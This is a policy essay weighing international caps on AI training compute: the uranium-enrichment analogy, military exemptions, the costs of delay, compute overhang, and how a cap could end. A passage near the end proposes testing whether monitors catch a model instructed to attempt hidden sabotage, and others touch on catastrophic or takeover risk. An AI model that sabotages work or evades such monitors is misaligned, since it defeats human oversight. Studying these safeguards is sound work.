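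Reactor fuel is much closer to bomb material than those figures suggest. Engineers measure the work of enrichment in separative work units. If the plant's waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, producing one kilogram of uranium at 90% takes about 193 units. Some 143, or nearly three-quarters, go into reaching 4%. By 20%, a level that some research reactors use, more than nine-tenths of the work is done. A country with a large civilian enrichment plant has therefore already learned to do most of what a bomb programme needs.

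Inspectors can still tell the two uses apart by measuring how enriched the uranium is and checking that none is missing. The system has sometimes failed, as in 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But a country that enriches declared uranium to 90% under inspection leaves physical evidence.

An AI model's weights don't show what it will be used for, since the same weights can plan a delivery route or an air campaign. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* compares compute with enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. It adds that manufacturers can build controls into chips, such as a licence that expires after a set number of operations. This makes chips easier to control than uranium in one respect, but counting operations doesn't reveal what they are for.

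Armed forces already use general-purpose models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese army described ChatBIT, a military assistant they had built on Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone could download. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop the researchers.

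A developer that keeps its weights private has more influence over how its model is used, but a government may not accept its conditions. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose and moved to exclude the company from military supply chains.

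States can still agree on rules for particular military uses. One example is the promise, which Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Such rules could make an accidental war less likely, but they don't limit how capable a military's AI may become. A rival would also find it hard to check whether an officer had made a decision or only approved a model's suggestion.

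### Exempt military and internal programmes

Governments may want any cap to exempt their armed forces. Nuclear inspections already have such an exemption. The standard inspection agreement lets a state without nuclear weapons withdraw uranium from inspection for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, so a country that used the exemption for similar submarines could hold bomb material that inspectors weren't allowed to check in the usual way.

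An AI exemption would be harder to contain. Suppose a treaty capped civilian training at 10^26 FLOP but let each state keep 5% of a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips for secret military work. At 10^15 useful operations a second each, those 5,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is more than the cap allows.

If a cap limited civilian AI but exempted military programmes, rivals would respond to the exempt programmes and not to the cap. In the trust dilemma, a state should hold back only if it is more than 84% sure that its rival will too. It can hardly be that sure if nobody can inspect the rival's strongest models. Each military would have reason to assume the worst and expand its own programme, and could use the researchers and chips that the cap had freed from civilian work.

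An exemption for models that companies use only internally has the same weakness. A rule that covered only products on sale would have missed much of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Companies that kept their best models to themselves would lose some revenue, which might slow them a little, but they would still get the research benefits.

States probably won't sign a cap that leaves them without any military AI, but the cap could exempt particular kinds of system rather than whole organisations. A missile's guidance software can't do AI research, so both sides could keep improving it without speeding up the race to superintelligence. Some narrow systems would still need limits. Software that found submarines reliably could threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, even if it could do nothing else.

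### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre offers another way to divide safe AI from dangerous AI. He argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence. A system that lacks even one of these properties is easier to manage. A narrow system can act only in its own field, and a passive one needs a person to carry out its plans. An office assistant that is general and autonomous but not very capable will probably fail at anything ambitious.

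This would leave a lot of AI available. Companies could still build superhuman narrow tools for science, or highly intelligent general advisers that only answer questions. Aguirre would steer them towards such products by reserving strict liability, which applies even without fault, for systems with all three properties. He also wants judges to be able to halt clearly dangerous work.

But the most useful agents combine all three. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it stressed that the model could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that the model had changed code throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. A passive adviser could have explained how to make the changes, but Stripe's engineers would still have had to make them. A company or country that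 gave up autonomous AI would therefore fall behind those that kept it.

Autonomy is also easy to add. Unlike a model's knowledge of virology, it depends mostly on the software around the model. A programmer can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by writing software that carries out its suggestions, returns the results and asks what to do next. A developer that keeps the weights private can look for this use and forbid it, but nobody can once the weights are public.

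Narrow tools can become part of a system that is capable, general and autonomous. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 designed proteins without human help. It chose where on each target a new protein should bind, ran specialised design programs and recovered when something failed. It produced strong drug candidates for nine of the 14 targets.

Aguirre's distinction is still a sensible basis for safety rules within one country. A hospital could use a powerful model as an adviser under light regulation, while a company that let the same model act alone would have to show that it could control the model. Strict liability would also give companies a reason to keep people in charge of an agent's riskiest steps. But when Aguirre made the proposal in 2025, he hoped to discourage companies from building full AGI. Highly capable agents are now on sale, so the same rules would require companies to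 restrict products that customers already depend on.

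## What would a cap cost, and how would it end?

People who propose caps admit that they would have major downsides. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. They accept these downsides because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. Most of the downsides grow the longer a cap lasts, so they depend heavily on when and how it ends.

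### Delayed medicine and lost services

About 170,000 people die every day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so delaying it costs lives. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building superintelligence immediately, instead of never, then lengthens the average life if

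(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

But few advocates of caps want to wait forever. When Bostrom lets people choose a date, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The best delay is short if safety research goes very fast, because AI soon becomes safe enough, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. He expects researchers to learn most once they have the finished system to study, so he would often move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

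Carlsmith uses similar reasoning to support a longer delay. Suppose superintelligence built today has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and a safe one would end ordinary deaths. Bostrom puts the average risk of dying at 2.5% a year, so waiting a year improves a person's chances only if it cuts the 30% to 28.2% or less (1 − 0.7 / 0.975). Carlsmith uses 0.75%, the share of the world's population that dies each year, so a cut to 29.5% is enough. If the aim is for humanity to survive, the danger in waiting is some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith puts that risk at 0.1% a year, so cutting the 30% by less than a tenth of a percentage point would justify a year's wait. He thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

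The choice between these figures is partly moral. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today, and Carlsmith considers it a glaring omission to ignore future generations. Bostrom (2003) calculated that a utilitarian who counts them should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. In the LessWrong discussion of the newer paper, he replied to critics that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only people alive today. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly favouring haste and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

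Customers would lose something too. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses an AI Futures Project scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to dominating top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a company instead put all its compute into safety research for 7.5 months, then developed AI at the original pace while doing more safety work than usual, the risk would fall to 8%. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years, but about half the value in the first two years. If safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes, customers would get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% over five years.

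The five-year losses look small because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the company earns. A company with no revenue for 30 months could hardly pay for that growth. Rules that reserve compute for customers, such as the AI Futures Project's, are easier to finance. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would limit the losses by slowing AI research only after it crosses a danger threshold. IFP would then encourage companies to move staff and compute into spreading existing AI more widely or making further research safer.

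### Who gains power under a cap?

A regulator can stop a dangerous project within one country without controlling any AI itself. Carlsmith compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. No neutral body could do the same job between the United States and China, because neither government would trust the body's staff with the details of a new model.

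Carlsmith worries most that states would merge their AI projects, or that one dominant country would impose the limit on the rest. Either would put enormous power in a few hands. He also finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research much scarier than chip inspections. Bostrom adds that a national security exemption could move AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of coups. The exempt group would also gain power because everyone else had stopped.

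Supporters of a cap reply that a race also concentrates power, in whichever company or government wins. Scher and colleagues think their treaty carries less authoritarian risk than the current path. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and adding sunset clauses, which make powers expire unless governments renew them. These protections are sensible, but a sunset clause also gives rivals a date by which to prepare for a new race.

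A cap could also shift power between countries. In principle it could preserve their relative positions, but if approving new models meant sharing the methods behind them, the leader would lose its advantage. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too unwilling to admit this. The leader would lose less if its followers depend on copying it, since they would slow down too, but it would still lose some of its advantage.

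### Compute overhang

A cap on training doesn't stop factories from making chips. If computing capacity doubles every six months, it doubles four times in two years, so a two-year cap ends with 16 times the original capacity (2^4). This is the compute overhang. Its size depends on what happens to chips and to the limit in the meantime:

| During the two years | Capacity at the end | Training allowed just before the end | Possible jump |
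|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, capacity doubles every six months | 16 | 1 | 16 times |
| Fixed limit, capacity grows 2.25 times a year | 5.1 | 1 | 5.1 times |
| Fixed limit, chip output stays at its starting rate | 3.8 | 1 | 3.8 times |
| Fixed limit, chip production stops | 1 | 1 | None |
| Limit doubles every year, capacity every six months | 16 | 4 | 4 times |

The growth rate of 2.25 comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 estimate of how fast the world's AI computing capacity would grow. "Freezing" chip production can mean holding output steady or stopping it, and only stopping it prevents a jump in hardware.

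Better methods add to the overhang. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which makes each chip eight times as useful after two years. Combined with a 16-fold increase in capacity, that is a 128-fold jump in effective compute. Progress on methods might slow under a cap, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically. Much of the eightfold gain could remain even if chip production stopped.

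In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so companies that had 16 times the compute after a two-year pause would do research four times as fast. The stage that would have taken 18 months would take about six and a half, and the pause would delay the end of that stage by only about a year. If capacity had not grown during the pause, the stage would still take 18 months.

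The faster finish can reduce the danger in this model. A one-year pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company later spends less time with dangerous AI models. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. But the calculation is based on the assumption that the danger of moving to a stronger AI model doesn't depend on how fast the company moves. People who fear an overhang expect faster moves to be more dangerous, since researchers and governments need time to study each AI model and adapt to it. If they are right, an early pause could also raise the risk.

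History is a poor guide to whether AI would leap forward after a cap ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for technologies that leapt forward after a halt and finds no clear case. Land speed records come close, and the US Navy between the world wars may too. A reader of AI Impacts reasonably objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper during a pause.

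Stopping chip production would probably slow AI progress as well as prevent a jump. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives that the length of task AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of task length. However, the paper's model rules out the scenario many advocates of caps fear, in which AI keeps accelerating through better software alone. A halt in chip production would also leave less compute for hospitals, scientists and other users of existing AI.

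Governments could instead raise the limit in steps, but it has to rise faster than capacity to use up the overhang. Suppose capacity doubles every six months, so that after two years under a fixed limit the gap is four doublings. If governments then double the limit every three months, it gains two doublings a year on capacity and closes the gap in two more years. If chip production stops when the steps begin, closing the gap takes one year.

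### Who decides when to raise the limit?

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests asking anyone who proposes a ban whether they have a vision of where it all ends up. A cap could end, or rise to the next level, in several ways:

| Condition | Who judges it | What happens if it is never met? |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Nobody | The date always arrives, whether or not AI is safe |
| A safety milestone | A regulator at home, but no obvious neutral body between rivals | The cap becomes permanent or collapses |
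| A vote | Legislators or member governments | Whoever can block a change decides |
| Proof that people can monitor the next model | Evaluators with access to the model | AI stays at the last level people can monitor |

A fixed end date is easy to enforce and stops a temporary cap from quietly becoming permanent, which is one of Bostrom's worries. But the date doesn't change with what researchers learn. Bostrom shows that decisions based on safety tests do better than a fixed delay, because people can launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't.

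His tests are too crude, though, to reliably tell a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% risk. A system with a 20% risk fails each test 20% of the time. If its risk stayed the same, it would pass five in a row 33% of the time, compared with 59% for a system with a 10% risk. The tests can still reject a terrible system, since one with an 80% risk would almost never pass all five.

It may also be impossible to meet both a safety milestone and a deadline. In Gan's scenario, the final model would carry 57 times the permitted monthly risk without any safety research. Fixing that would take at least 17 months, even if the company used all its compute for it. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 34 months, but a deadline that allows a year's delay leaves only 30. A government would then have to break its promise on either the milestone or the deadline, so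 it should say in advance which one.

Carlsmith opposes extremely demanding milestones for ending a cap, such as a formal proof of safety or near-total scientific consensus, because other dangers continue while the world waits. He would let the standard change if illegal projects were catching up. That is realistic, but it gives anyone who cheats some influence over when the cap ends.

A vote makes sense for choices that involve values as well as evidence. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, not any one lab, should decide the pace of AI. Either the United States or China could keep a joint cap in place if raising it required both to agree, and either could end the cap if it expired unless both renewed it.

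Proving that people can monitor the next model is a narrower condition than proving that it is safe. Evaluators could instruct a model to attempt hidden sabotage and count how often the monitors catch it. But they can't fully test a model before it is trained, so developers would have to increase capability in small steps and train each new model with safeguards in place. Monitoring also helps only if people can stop a model in time once they see what it is doing.

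### A new race on the day the cap ends

While a cap holds, companies can collect data, write code and build data centres for the training runs they plan to start afterwards. If the cap ends all at once, each company has a reason to start immediately because its rivals will. Companies that were behind may also have caught up during the cap, which would leave the leader no time to spend on safety.

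AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists three ways a ceiling on training might disappear suddenly. The ceiling could expire without renewal, a condition for ending it could be met, or the government could repeal it. Governments can plan for the first two by replacing the ceiling with a slightly higher one and keeping the inspectors in place. Each company then gains less by moving first, because the next limit is close. A sudden repeal or a country's withdrawal is harder to prepare for, and the possible jump grows as chips accumulate.

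Illegal projects also limit how long governments can wait. At the rate of algorithmic progress Carlsmith cites, a project with 10% of the leader's compute would match a halted leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. The leader might then have to resume even if its models were not yet safe.

### Is restraint worth the cost?

Carlsmith argues that people who accept that slowing AI might be necessary for humanity's survival, but still reject slowing it, are in effect saying that "our plan is to die" if it does prove necessary. He thinks a wise and well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for several years. In the actual world, he expects that a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, and he considers those years the most valuable for safety research. He would keep working on alignment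 in the meantime, with AI doing much of the research, and disagrees with those who would put all their effort into a ban.

Bostrom's best objection is that real pauses may be much worse than ideal ones. Governments could pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it mattered. They could write rules that add paperwork without improving safety, or drive AI development to less careful countries. A pause could also cause a recession and make countries more hostile to each other. Carlsmith accepts that badly designed restraint can do harm, and that the downsides could outweigh the benefits even while some risk from misaligned AI remains.

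They therefore disagree less about a short pause near the most dangerous stage than about a long one that starts now. The objection that a pause would come too early has weakened as AI has taken over more of the work of building AI. But Bostrom's reasons for keeping a pause short still apply. People continue to die of diseases that better AI might cure, and chips and methods keep improving while governments wait.
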